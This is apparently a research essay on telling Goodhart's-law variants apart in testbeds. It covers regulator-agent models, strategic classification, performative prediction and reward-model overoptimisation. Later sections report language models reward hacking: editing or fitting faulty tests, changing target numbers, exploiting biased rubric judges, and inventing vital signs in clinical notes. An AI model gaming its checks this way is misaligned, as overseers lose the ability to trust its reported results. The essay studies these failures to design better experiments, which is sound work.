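Manheim and Garrabrant give a model of this, which they call Campbell's law after a social scientist who observed that people corrupt the indicators used to judge them. The regulator's goal is G_R and its proxy is M_R = G_R + X, where X is an error. The agent has its own goal, G_A. Once the agent knows the regulator's proxy, it adopts the metric M_A = G_A · X and removes the states that score badly on it. The regulator then picks from the remaining states.

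Suppose G_R, G_A and X are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The regulator picks a state with the highest proxy value, 2, where G_R and X are both 1. Without the agent, G_A is 1 in half of these states. If the agent first removes every state where G_A · X is −1, then G_A equals X in the remaining states. The regulator still picks a state where X is 1, so G_A is also 1 and the agent's goal is always met.

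The agent gains nothing until the regulator acts, because G_A is still 1 in only half of the remaining states. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) calls such a choice of metric purely parasitic. The regulator can't detect the removal by checking how well its proxy correlates with its goal, because the correlation is 0.71 both before and after.

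Normal draws give a similar result. If all three variables are standard normal and the regulator picks the best of 100 states, the agent's goal averages 0 when the agent doesn't interfere and about 0.78 when it lets through only states where G_A · X is positive. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the agent's metric is uncorrelated with its goal over the full set of states, but this requires X to average zero.

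In this model, the regulator's pick has G_R = 1 with or without the agent, so the regulator loses nothing and an experimenter who recorded only G_R would see no failure. Manheim and Garrabrant say the agent's selection makes the proxy less useful for the original goal, but that doesn't follow when the two goals are independent.

The smallest change that makes the regulator's goal fall is to oppose the two goals by setting G_A = −G_R, as Manheim does in a later model. Only four states are then possible:

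| G_R | X | Regulator's proxy, G_R + X | Agent's metric, −G_R · X | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | Remove |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | Remove |

The two remaining states have the same proxy value, so the regulator can only guess, and its goal value averages 0 instead of 1. If the error counts double, so that M_R = G_R + 2X, the remaining states have proxy values of −1 and 1. The regulator picks the state with proxy value 1, where its goal value is −1, which is worse than the average for a random pick from the original four.

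In Manheim's model, the opponent only worsens ordinary regressional error, by exploiting a proxy that is noisier for some options than for others. Suppose the regulator can measure 100 options exactly and another 100 with noise of variance 3, and the goal is standard normal in both groups. If an opponent hides the exactly measured options, the goal value of the regulator's top-scoring option averages 1.25, compared with 2.51 if a friend hides the noisy ones.

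Manheim's real-world example is Enron, an energy company that legally manipulated electricity prices. The grid's software set prices by a known optimisation method, so a power plant owner could schedule maintenance closures based on how they would affect prices.

### Paying for the proxy

A testbed for the cobra effect needs an agent that already has a goal, a proxy-based reward that the experimenter can vary, and a cause of the proxy that the regulator didn't consider.

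Suppose a villager has ten days a month and can catch one wild cobra a day. Each of the first two he kills is worth 1.5 rupees to him in safety, and a day's rest is worth 0.5. He can also rent a pen for 12 rupees a month and breed three cobras a day. The regulator wants fewer wild cobras but counts dead cobras.

| Payment per dead cobra (rupees) | What the villager does | Dead cobras counted | Wild cobras killed |
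|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hunts for two days and rests | 2 | 2 |
| 0.60 | Hunts for ten days | 10 | 10 |
| 1.00 | Breeds for ten days | 30 | 0 |

This is a Goodhart curve with payment as the optimisation pressure. The switch comes at 0.75 rupees, and above that the village is worse off than with no scheme, even before anyone releases a cobra. Before the scheme, every dead cobra was a wild one, so the proxy was perfect in undisturbed data. If the experimenter removes the pen, a payment of 1 rupee gets ten wild cobras killed, so the failure needs both the payment and the overlooked cause.

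Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the paid agent only selects. A club that pays a scout by the centimetre of player height gives him a reason to look through more players, but the outcome is the same as if the club had searched a longer list itself. A builder who wants the second agent to make a visible difference should let it change something as well as select.

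### A published rule and the people it judges

The most developed testbeds of this kind come from research on strategic classification, the study of decision rules that people can see and respond to. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people by their features. The Contestant may then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would be rejected will change their features if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The Jury's score is the share of people it classifies correctly, judged by their original features.

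Their opening example is a school that admits pupils by the number of books at home, which predicts success but which parents can increase by buying more. Suppose pupils have between 0 and 200 books, spread evenly, and those with at least 100 are qualified. If a book costs 0.1, a family will buy up to 20. With a published cutoff of 100, everyone who starts with more than 80 books gets in, including the 10% of pupils who start with between 80 and 100 and are unqualified.

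The Jury fixes this by raising the cutoff to 120. Families with more than 100 books then buy enough to pass, and the rest don't find it worthwhile. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an equivalent example, in which moving a cutoff from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy.

| Books a family will buy | Accuracy with a cutoff of 100 | Accuracy with a cutoff of 120 |
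|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 75% | 85% |
| 100 | 50% | 60% |

The higher cutoff is right only if families game as much as the school expects. It also makes qualified pupils between 100 and 120 buy an average of ten useless books each, a cost that accuracy doesn't measure. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) cites earlier work that found this social cost in robust classifiers generally.

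With many features, Hardt and colleagues solve the problem for "separable" costs. Here each set of features has a score, and the cost of a change is roughly the new score minus the old one, or zero if that is negative. The Jury should judge people only by this score, because anything they can change at no cost is useless as evidence. It should also raise the cutoff to allow for the costs people will accept to pass. For general costs, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably doesn't exist.

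*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because they imply that, for any two sets of features, changing one into the other is free in at least one direction. If one pupil has many books and poor grades and another has few books and good grades, at least one of them could acquire the other's features at no cost.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They used 15 features and assumed, for example, that a spammer loses revenue by deleting a link but can add words with little effort. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming, and even when its cost function was somewhat wrong. The experiment shows that the method tolerates errors in the model of gaming, but the spammers' responses were simulated, so it doesn't show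 that real spammers behave like the model.

Applicants in this game can share an interest with the regulator, since a good student and a good college both gain when the college admits the student. According to *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024), agents in some earlier models wanted only to mislead the learner and didn't care how it labelled them. In the two-selector model, the agent's goal can likewise be independent of the regulator's or opposed to it. In both cases it counts as a second agent, because its goal doesn't depend on the proxy.

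### When the response is an improvement

In that game, the Jury's accuracy depends on pupils' original features, so no purchase can make a pupil better. Real applicants sometimes improve. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source software. If skill leads people to contribute, extra contributions improve an applicant's rating but not their skill. If contributing builds skill, they improve both.

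They define the improvement that a rule f produces as

I(f) = average true quality after people respond − average true quality before.

If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, they say it encourages gaming.

Whether a rule encourages improvement or gaming depends on how much effort each change takes, as well as on whether the rule uses only causes of quality. In one of their examples, practice X raises skill Y, and skill raises the quality of a portfolio Z, so Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise. The company rewards only Z, which has no effect on skill. Changing practice by a and the portfolio by b takes an applicant ½(pa² + 2qab + rb²) in effort. When q is negative, raising both together takes less effort than raising each separately.

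| p, q, r | Change in practice | Change in portfolio | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 2, −1, 1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | −1 | +2 | −1 |

The rule and causal diagram are the same in every row, but the applicant games the rule in the first, improves in the second and gets worse in the third. Whether a response is gaming therefore depends on both the causal diagram and the agent's costs, so a testbed has to specify both.

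Miller and colleagues also prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can work out causal directions. Suppose one of two variables, V and W, causes the other, but we don't know which. Treat W as the quality to improve, let the agent change V without penalty, and make the penalty for changing anything else too large to be worthwhile. V causes W if some rule encourages improvement, and W causes V if no rule does. The proof assumes that acting on a cause can always improve its effect on average, which isn't true of every causal system.

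Good rules are still possible, but they depend on causal knowledge. The builder of a testbed has that knowledge because they wrote the diagram, but should hide it from the regulator. The regulator may be able to recover some of it from how applicants respond. In *Gaming Helps!*, the decision-maker doesn't know which features affect quality and uses people's strategic changes to find out. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that other methods treat published rules as a kind of natural experiment, but that these methods work only for predicting quantities, not for accept-or-reject decisions.

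### Retraining on people who respond

Institutions often deal with gaming by retraining on new data. Suppose the school starts with a cutoff of 100 books and raises it by one whenever doing so would have reduced its errors on the latest applicants. Many unqualified pupils have exactly 100 books, so the school raises the cutoff to 101. Families respond by getting to 101, and the school raises it to 102.

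When the cutoff is 110, half the pupils at the cutoff are qualified, so raising it no longer looks worthwhile. The school stops there with 95% accuracy and never discovers that a cutoff of 120 would have given 100%.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this process in general, with strategic classification as a special case. A prediction is performative if it changes what it predicts. D(θ) is the data that result from using a model with parameters θ, and the model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). A cutoff of 110 is performatively stable, because no other cutoff does better on the data that 110 produces. The performatively optimal cutoff is 120, since no other cutoff has a lower performative risk.

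Their simulator, part of a software package called WhyNot, is a ready-made testbed. It uses real credit records and a standard classifier that predicts default. Applicants can change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Each applicant shifts the changeable features x to

x − ε × θ,

where θ contains the classifier's weights on those features and ε sets how cheaply applicants can move. Whether they default doesn't change, so every shift is gaming.

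Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε is below γ/β, where γ measures how strongly convex the loss is and β how quickly its gradient can change. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close under similar conditions. The school's hard cutoff doesn't meet these conditions, so retraining can stop well short of the best rule.

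Later simulations mostly vary the strength of the response. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) lets applicants in the same dataset change every feature and sets ε to 10, because the effect disappears at small values of ε. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) compares ordinary training with training that anticipates the shift, using synthetic and credit data. The two perform similarly when the shift is small, and anticipation helps more as the shift grows.

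Performative effects aren't always adversarial. A bank that charges a risky borrower more interest may itself make default more likely. In the simulated lending market of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), higher rates shift the pool of borrowers towards riskier ones. The average risk score can rise from 0.50 to almost 0.67, but the chance of default at each score stays the same. The score is still as good a guide to each borrower as before, so this isn't a Goodhart failure of the score. To detect such a failure, a builder would need to check the relation between proxy and goal as well as whether the data have changed.

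### What the agent knows and how much it can do

A weakness of the eight-state model is that an agent allowed to remove half of the states doesn't need to know the proxy. It can remove every state where G_A is −1 and achieve its goal whatever the regulator measures. This isn't Goodhart's law, because the agent isn't responding to the metric.

Limiting the agent to a quarter of the states fixes this. Suppose the regulator has two equally good proxies, G_R + X and G_R + Y, and the agent can see its own goal and the errors X and Y, but not the regulator's goal G_R.

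| What the agent knows about the proxy | How often it gets its goal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| The regulator will toss a coin between the two proxies | 83% |
| The regulator will use G_R + X | 100% |

The figure is 50% with no agent, 67% with an agent that doesn't know the metric, and 100% with an agent that responds to it. Only the rise from 67% to 100% comes from responding to the metric, so a testbed should include a run in which the agent acts without knowing the metric.

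The table also quantifies how well some familiar defences work. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends considering secrecy, randomisation and choosing the metric after people have acted, but warns that secrecy can damage trust and make a system seem unfair. Hardt and colleagues doubt that a rule can stay secret, because outsiders can learn it from its decisions. Randomisation is also fragile, because an agent that can see G_R as well needs to remove only three states in sixteen to defeat the coin toss completely.

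Quantilising, or choosing at random among the best options, is another possible defence. Manheim argues that this helps stop an agent from exploiting others but doesn't protect that agent from being exploited. In the original eight-state model, a regulator that picks at random from the top half, ranked by the proxy, reduces the other agent's success rate from 100% to 75%, but the regulator's score on its own goal falls from 1 to 0.5.

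In some simulators, the agents know nothing about the rule. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) uses resample-if-rejected, in which a rejected credit applicant returns with changeable features redrawn at random. If rejected pupils in the books example did this once, half of the unqualified ones would pass, and accuracy would fall to 75% even though no pupil knew the cutoff. Neither the applicants nor the pupils count as a second agent under the checklist for adversarial Goodhart, because they respond to rejection rather than to the metric.

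The regulator may also be uncertain about the agent. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the regulator doesn't know people's true features or costs and has to improve its rule over many rounds. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) adds agents who return and care about later rounds. Such an agent might accept a bad result in one round to mislead the regulator and do better later, which an agent that considers only the current round would never do.

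Most of these testbeds calculate the agent's best response with a formula, so the agent always finds the exploit. A learning agent may miss it, so a run without a failure is weak evidence that the proxy is safe. It makes sense to start with the formula and switch to a learner after confirming that the exploit exists.

### Grids, language models and harmless crowds

Adding agents can cause failures even if none of them is an adversary. One of Manheim's categories of multi-agent failure is accidental steering, where several agents together push a system past a limit that none of them would have reached alone. In one of his models, each agent sees only its own contribution, and the shared goal rises with the total up to a threshold and is negative beyond it. With two agents and a threshold of 10, contributions of 5 each give a goal of 10. Contributions of 6 each raise both agents' metrics but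 give a goal of −12. This is extremal Goodhart with two participants, so a builder should run the testbed with cooperative agents as a control.

A builder can put the two-selector model on a grid by giving each of the eight states a room with its proxy value shown on the door. The agent gets two locks and a few moves before the regulator enters the unlocked room with the highest proxy value. The agent's reward is G_A for that room. If the builder then changes the proxy values and retrains the agent with the same reward, a real adversary should lock different doors.

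The same design works for language models if one model chooses which reports to pass on and another picks the report with the best score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* separates several settings the builder would need to choose, including which operations each agent may use, which agents it may message, and what carries over between runs. Memory matters most here because a model that keeps notes between runs can learn what the judge rewards, whereas one that starts fresh has only the information in its prompt. Running both versions would show how much of the failure depends on learning the metric.

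## Learned reward models and language-model testbeds

In most of the testbeds so far, the designer writes the proxy by hand. Developers of language models usually train a reward model instead, often from people's choices between pairs of answers. The goal is then hard to compute, because people would have to judge every answer the optimiser tries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a large reward model in place of people.

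### A gold model and its proxies

The experiments used language models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old. The "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its score served as the goal. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded its proxy and gold scores. They set the starting model's average score to zero.

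They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted a formula for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and β determines how soon it turns down. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2 (4 nats, or about 150 samples) and returns to its starting level at d = 4 (16 nats, or about 24 million samples). The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

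The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results of a search with n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold scores of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model and a 6-billion-parameter one peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the size of the language model mattered less than one might expect.

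### What they measured and what they inferred

Gao, Schulman and Hilton discuss their results in terms of all four variants. They link regressional Goodhart to the linear term. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. The normal random-function testbed supports this link, because its goal divided by d stays between 0.92 and 0.95 from 10 to 10,000 options. Purely regressional error therefore produces an almost straight line.

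The amount is an interpretation, though. A straight line fitted the best-of-n proxy scores poorly, so one of the two slopes is uncertain. For reinforcement learning, the amount also depends on the units of KL divergence, because switching from nats to bits mixes some of β into α.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests that extremal Goodhart causes most of the downturn, and links it to β. The paper's testbed has the fitting region that the checklist requires, because the proxies learned from the language model's ordinary answers. In its measurements, β falls as proxy size increases. The paper interprets this as a sign that larger proxies are more robust, but they may just make fewer errors everywhere, including on ordinary answers.

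The downturn doesn't settle the matter either, because the glitch testbed also produced one with independent errors and no fitting region. If best-of-n pushed the gold score below zero, that would at least rule out independent noise. A more direct test would be to collect gold labels for the optimised answers, retrain the proxy on them and continue optimising. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" calculates that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the optimisation into k such rounds would add βd log k to the gold score and leave the α term unchanged, but it does not run this experiment.

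Their results don't separate causal from regressional Goodhart, because they expect the two to look much alike. Their example is a proxy that learns to reward length because informative answers tend to be long. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* simulates a similar case, in which a hidden variable affects both the quality of an answer's content and its length, but people's ratings depend only on content. The reward model receives an exact measure of length but a noisy measure of content.

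Suppose content and length each equal a hidden variable plus noise, and the reward model observes content with further noise. The hidden variable and each noise term have variance 1. If ratings equal twice the content, plus noise, a linear reward model gives observed content a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 0.4. Among natural answers, each extra unit of length goes with a rating 1 point higher on average. Padding an answer by one unit raises its reward by 0.4 but doesn't change its rating. An experimenter can therefore separate this effect from ordinary noise by deliberately padding answers.

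The 2022 results include a rough version of the coach's check, because best-of-n only selects among a model's outputs, while reinforcement learning changes the model. At the same proxy score, the two methods gave fairly similar gold scores. Reinforcement learning's gold score was lower at first but reached a higher peak. If reinforcement learning had mainly inflated features like length, its gold score should have stayed clearly lower. This is only weak evidence against a large causal effect, because different search methods can also produce different gaps between proxy and gold scores, and the comparison uses average scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton do not draw this conclusion.

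"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" sets adversarial Goodhart aside on the judgement that its models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy. The paper did not test this judgement, and it warns that its scaling laws might break down with more capable models. Current models can recognise and exploit weaknesses in how they are scored, so this reason for excluding adversarial Goodhart no longer holds.

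However, a testbed with a capable model is adversarial only if the model also has a goal that it would keep if the proxy changed. The builder has to supply that goal or start from a model that already has one.

### Coding tasks with flawed or editable tests

Some evidence for this change comes from coding tasks, where the proxy is whether a program passes its tests. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. They told models to follow the written task, so a model that passes the tests must have broken its instructions.

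GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one version based on SWE-bench, which contains realistic problems in large software projects. It passed 2.9% in the corresponding version of LiveCodeBench, which has shorter algorithmic problems. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

On another version of LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's rate of exploiting tests fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and point out faulty tests. A model with a fixed goal of its own would probably be less sensitive to wording, so these results show that models can exploit tests, but not that they are adversaries.

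ImpossibleBench is also an unusual Goodhart testbed because passing the tests on its altered tasks never indicates success, so there is no relation between proxy and goal for optimisation to break. The original benchmarks have such a relation, since their tests usually track the written task. A builder could learn the relation there and then introduce faulty tests, but then the experimenter, not the optimiser, would have broken it.

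Whether models can edit the tests also affects the classification. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, models could no longer pass by editing them, but some still wrote code that fitted the faulty tests. Editing a test intervenes on the measurement, whereas code that fits a faulty test is a bad option with a high score, and it would get the same score if someone had written it by accident.

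*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smaller environment that suits the causal variant better. A model has to combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. One file contains the problem and a space for the answer, another contains the test, and the model can change both. The proxy is 1 if the test passes, and the goal is 1 if the answer solves the original problem.

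| Model | Training | Passed without solving the problem | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Example solutions, then reinforcement learning | 96.3% | The test |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning only | 60.7% | The target number |

Both are cases of metric manipulation. If a model changes nothing except its answer, a pass always means it has solved the problem, so the average goal value among passing answers is 1. For the 7B model, it is at most 0.04. A pass is also an ordinary proxy value, unlike the enormous rewards from moving a register in REALab, so extremal Goodhart doesn't complicate the comparison.

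The environment doesn't produce the failure reliably. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. The 7B model in the table, one of the other six, began to cheat after learning from about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which happened to include cheating. Llama3.1-8B still did not cheat after such training.

The cheating also carried over to other coding tasks. By the rule proposed earlier, this isn't adversarial Goodhart, because a model that optimizes for passing whatever test it faces is still optimizing the proxy, not a goal that persists when the proxy changes.

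Researchers disagree about how realistic such environments are. Khalifa and colleagues say others have documented the same kind of tampering in production training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also gives a coding model write access to its evaluator, but warns that this isn't meant to represent a typical production setup. To classify a mechanism, being able to remove the exploit and rerun the task matters more than realism. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a general way to do this, by wrapping an existing environment in a layer that adds known exploits and automatically checks whether an agent has used them.

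### Rubrics and biased judges

Many open-ended tasks have no test to run. Developers instead give a language model a rubric, a list of criteria, and use its marks as the reward for training another model. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a testbed called CHERRL by adding a known bias to the judge:

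proxy = clean score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if an answer has some chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. The clean score serves as the goal, and the experimenter records both. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with four biases on each of two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the proxy kept rising while the clean score fell or stopped improving.

The bonus plays the same role as the coordinate z in the earlier random functions. Suppose a tenth of an untrained model's answers with a proxy score of 0.8 contain self-praise. The self-praising answers have a clean score of 0.3 and the rest have 0.8, for an average of 0.75. If a trained model praises itself in every answer, all its answers with a proxy score of 0.8 have a clean score of 0.3. The difference of 0.45 is causal, because the model has learned to set a feature that used to vary for other reasons. If the clean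 score can't exceed 1, any answer with a proxy score above 1 must contain self-praise, whether or not the model was trained, so the causal difference disappears at those scores.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how each feature related to success during the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation began. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 if answers with the feature succeed more often than answers without it. On the instruction-following dataset, the results were:

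| Feature the judge favours | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

A feature correlated with good answers becomes more common as the model improves, which may be why the model finds the bonus sooner. The other dataset showed the same order, but six runs is a small sample, and the features also differ in other ways.

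*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares a training judge with a stronger one and points out that a fixed bias in either judge can't make their scores diverge during training, because it shifts that judge's whole score curve by a constant. CHERRL's bonus is always 0.5, but the average bias grows as more answers earn the bonus. The stronger judge in such comparisons isn't ground truth, as *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges.

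In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with a weak or a strong judge, without adding a bias, and checked the judge's marks with three other models. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

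The kinds of mistake barely changed during training. The weak judge had already wrongly accepted about 10% of medical criteria in the untrained model's answers. Training seems to have selected for existing errors more than it changed the regime, which might be expected to bring new kinds of error. So the failure seems at least partly regressional, although Mahmoud and colleagues don't classify it this way.

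They also found a failure that a better judge didn't fix. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, checkers who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while checkers without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. This resembles the testbeds in which attributes share a budget and the proxy omits some of them.

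### Correcting a judge where it overrates rare answers

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied a remedy that also works as a test for extremal Goodhart. In their setup, a developer has a cheap judge and can afford a few expert labels to correct it before training. Developers usually collect these labels on ordinary answers from the current model, but such labels will seldom reveal the problem if the judge overrates only rare answers.

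Their analysis assumes that training against a judge j changes the model's probability of each answer x from π(x) to a value proportional to

π(x) × e^(βj(x)),

where β is the optimisation pressure, not the coefficient in the 2022 formulas. At β = 4, overrating a wrong answer by 0.75 multiplies its odds by about 20. An answer with a probability of 3.1% would then have a probability of about 39%.

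Envelope sampling considers every reward function within a set distance of the judge. For each answer, it takes the highest probability that the answer could have after training on any one of those rewards. It then scales these probabilities to add up to 1 and samples answers for labelling from the resulting distribution. This distribution favours answers that are unlikely now but could become common after training.

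In one experiment, a model answered quiz questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's answer. It was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation against the judge and 37.7% afterwards. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels drawn from the model's ordinary answers, but 2.1% with 256 labels drawn from the envelope. Finding every answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the ordinary model.

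They also trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, including invented ones. They rewrote its rubric using eight labelled notes, chosen in one of the two ways, and then trained the model:

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
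| After training, rubric corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, rubric corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The main benefit was avoiding harm, since quality was barely better than the untrained model's. A more capable language model supplied both the labels and the quality scores, so the experiment doesn't show that physicians would agree.

By the checklist, the runs with ordinary labels are good examples of extremal Goodhart, and the labelled answers are the fitting region. The envelope runs instead place the labels on answers the optimiser is likely to reach, and the failure mostly disappears. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had no such comparison when they attributed their downturn to extremal Goodhart. Like any fixed table of options, the quiz can't show causal Goodhart.

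### Labels without experiments

No published experiment appears to separate all four variants in language models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in language-model evaluation, calls problems such as reward overoptimisation and a preference for long answers "candidate analogues" of the variants. According to the review, the taxonomy can help people design tests but doesn't establish which mechanism caused an observed failure.

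A large 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, instead classifies reward hacking by what the model exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts that reach an answer without the proper reasoning, weaknesses in the evaluator, or the environment in which the evaluation runs. The survey attributes all four to rewards compressing complicated goals into simple scores, optimisation searching for the gaps between the two, and models and evaluators adapting to each other.

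These levels don't correspond neatly to the Goodhart variants. Tampering with the environment is usually metric manipulation, which is causal Goodhart, and exploiting an evaluator's weakness is not necessarily adversarial. A model that writes overlong answers could be showing regressional, extremal or causal Goodhart, depending on where the reward model learned to reward length and whether the optimiser only selected long answers or made answers longer.

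Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, apply the four Goodhart names to types of exploit in Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' attempts at command-line tasks. They call empty implementations extremal, loopholes in the task's constraints causal, and answers taken from the checking code adversarial. They assign these labels by definition and leave labelling individual attempts to future work.

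They define adversarial Goodhart as an optimiser actively exploiting the gap between proxy and goal, which would cover most of a collection of deliberate exploits. Copying an expected answer or using a loophole does not on its own meet the checklist's requirements for these labels.

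## Telling which variant a run shows

All four variants can produce a high proxy value but a disappointing goal value. To find out which one is responsible, an experimenter can remove one possible cause at a time and repeat the run.

Before that, it helps to train the same optimiser directly on the goal. If it still does badly, the proxy is not the only problem. For example, Ashton's off-policy dog pressed the barometer's button even though it received the true reward.

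*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, proposes two running measures of whether proxy and goal have parted. One is the correlation between the two rewards over a recent window of training, which should stay near 1. The other is the regret gap:

proxy gain − α × true gain.

Both gains are measured from the start of training, and α is the ratio of proxy gain to true reward gain over the first tenth of the run.

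These are useful warning signs, but neither identifies a mechanism, and one can appear without the other. In the normal random-function testbed, regressional error produces a drop in correlation but no regret gap. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.71 over all options but only 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy, even though those top options are better, with an average goal of 1.88 against 0 overall. The regret gap stays at zero because, at every level of search, the proxy rises by 2 for every 1 the goal rises, and α accounts for that ratio.

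### Four changes, one at a time

Each variant depends on something in the checklist that the experimenter can take away.

| Change | Variant it points to if the goal recovers |
|---|---|
| Make the proxy less noisy | Regressional |
| Keep the optimiser inside the fitting region | Extremal |
| Stop the optimiser from acting on the measurement | Causal |
| Freeze the second agent, or hide the metric from it | Adversarial |

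The usual way to reduce noise is to read the proxy several times and average the readings. With independent normal noise, the improvement is predictable. Picking the best of 100 options gives an average goal of 1.77 with one reading of each option and 2.24 with four, out of a possible 2.51. If the goal improves less than predicted, some of the error is not averaging out. This can still be regressional Goodhart, because a judge that overrates a particular answer will overrate it in all four readings. The experimenter then has to redraw the error itself, for example by retraining the proxy on fresh labels.

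Keeping the optimiser inside the fitting region also gives it fewer options, which weakens every kind of failure. A fair comparison lets it search as many options inside the region as it searched without the restriction. The restriction may also exclude something other than extreme states. In the tomato gridworld, keeping the agent among the tomatoes would also keep it away from the bucket, so a causal failure would disappear and look like an extremal one.

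To test for causal Goodhart, the experimenter can disable the action that affects the measurement, or use a coin toss to decide whether it works and compare the results with undisturbed data. The runs compared must have the same proxy value. The neural-network experiment in *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart* compared points within 0.01 of each proxy value. In each of these bands, the "Goodhart error" was the average goal value of the optimised points minus that of the random points.

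Local search alone can produce such a difference, so the experimenter should measure it again with the action disabled and count only the excess. If the band contains no undisturbed runs, the comparison is impossible and the failure may be partly extremal.

One test is to freeze the second agent, so that it repeats what it did before anyone used the proxy. If the goal recovers, the agent's response mattered, but the agent need not be an adversary, because cooperative agents can also push a system too far together. Hiding the metric from the agent is a more specific test. It can fail if the agent has already learned the metric or can work it out from the regulator's decisions, so the agent should start untrained and should not see those decisions.

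### Three failures in the block world

The forum contributor who asked for a way to tell the variants apart suggested a world in which an agent pushes a block towards a goal square and receives a score based on distance. The goal and the proxy are on the same scale if the goal is 10 minus the real distance and the proxy score is 10 minus the measured distance, with both distances counted in columns.

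The contributor proposed and labelled three failures. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect requires that optimisation cause the relation between proxy and goal to collapse, and most of these cases don't meet it.

In training, the goal square is always against the right wall. In the test, the experimenter puts it somewhere else, and the agent still pushes the block to the right wall. If the goal square is now in column 2 and the block ends in column 10, the distance is 8, so the proxy score and the true goal value are both 2, and the proxy correctly records a failure. The contributor called this a change in regime, which it is, but the experimenter caused it by moving the goal square.

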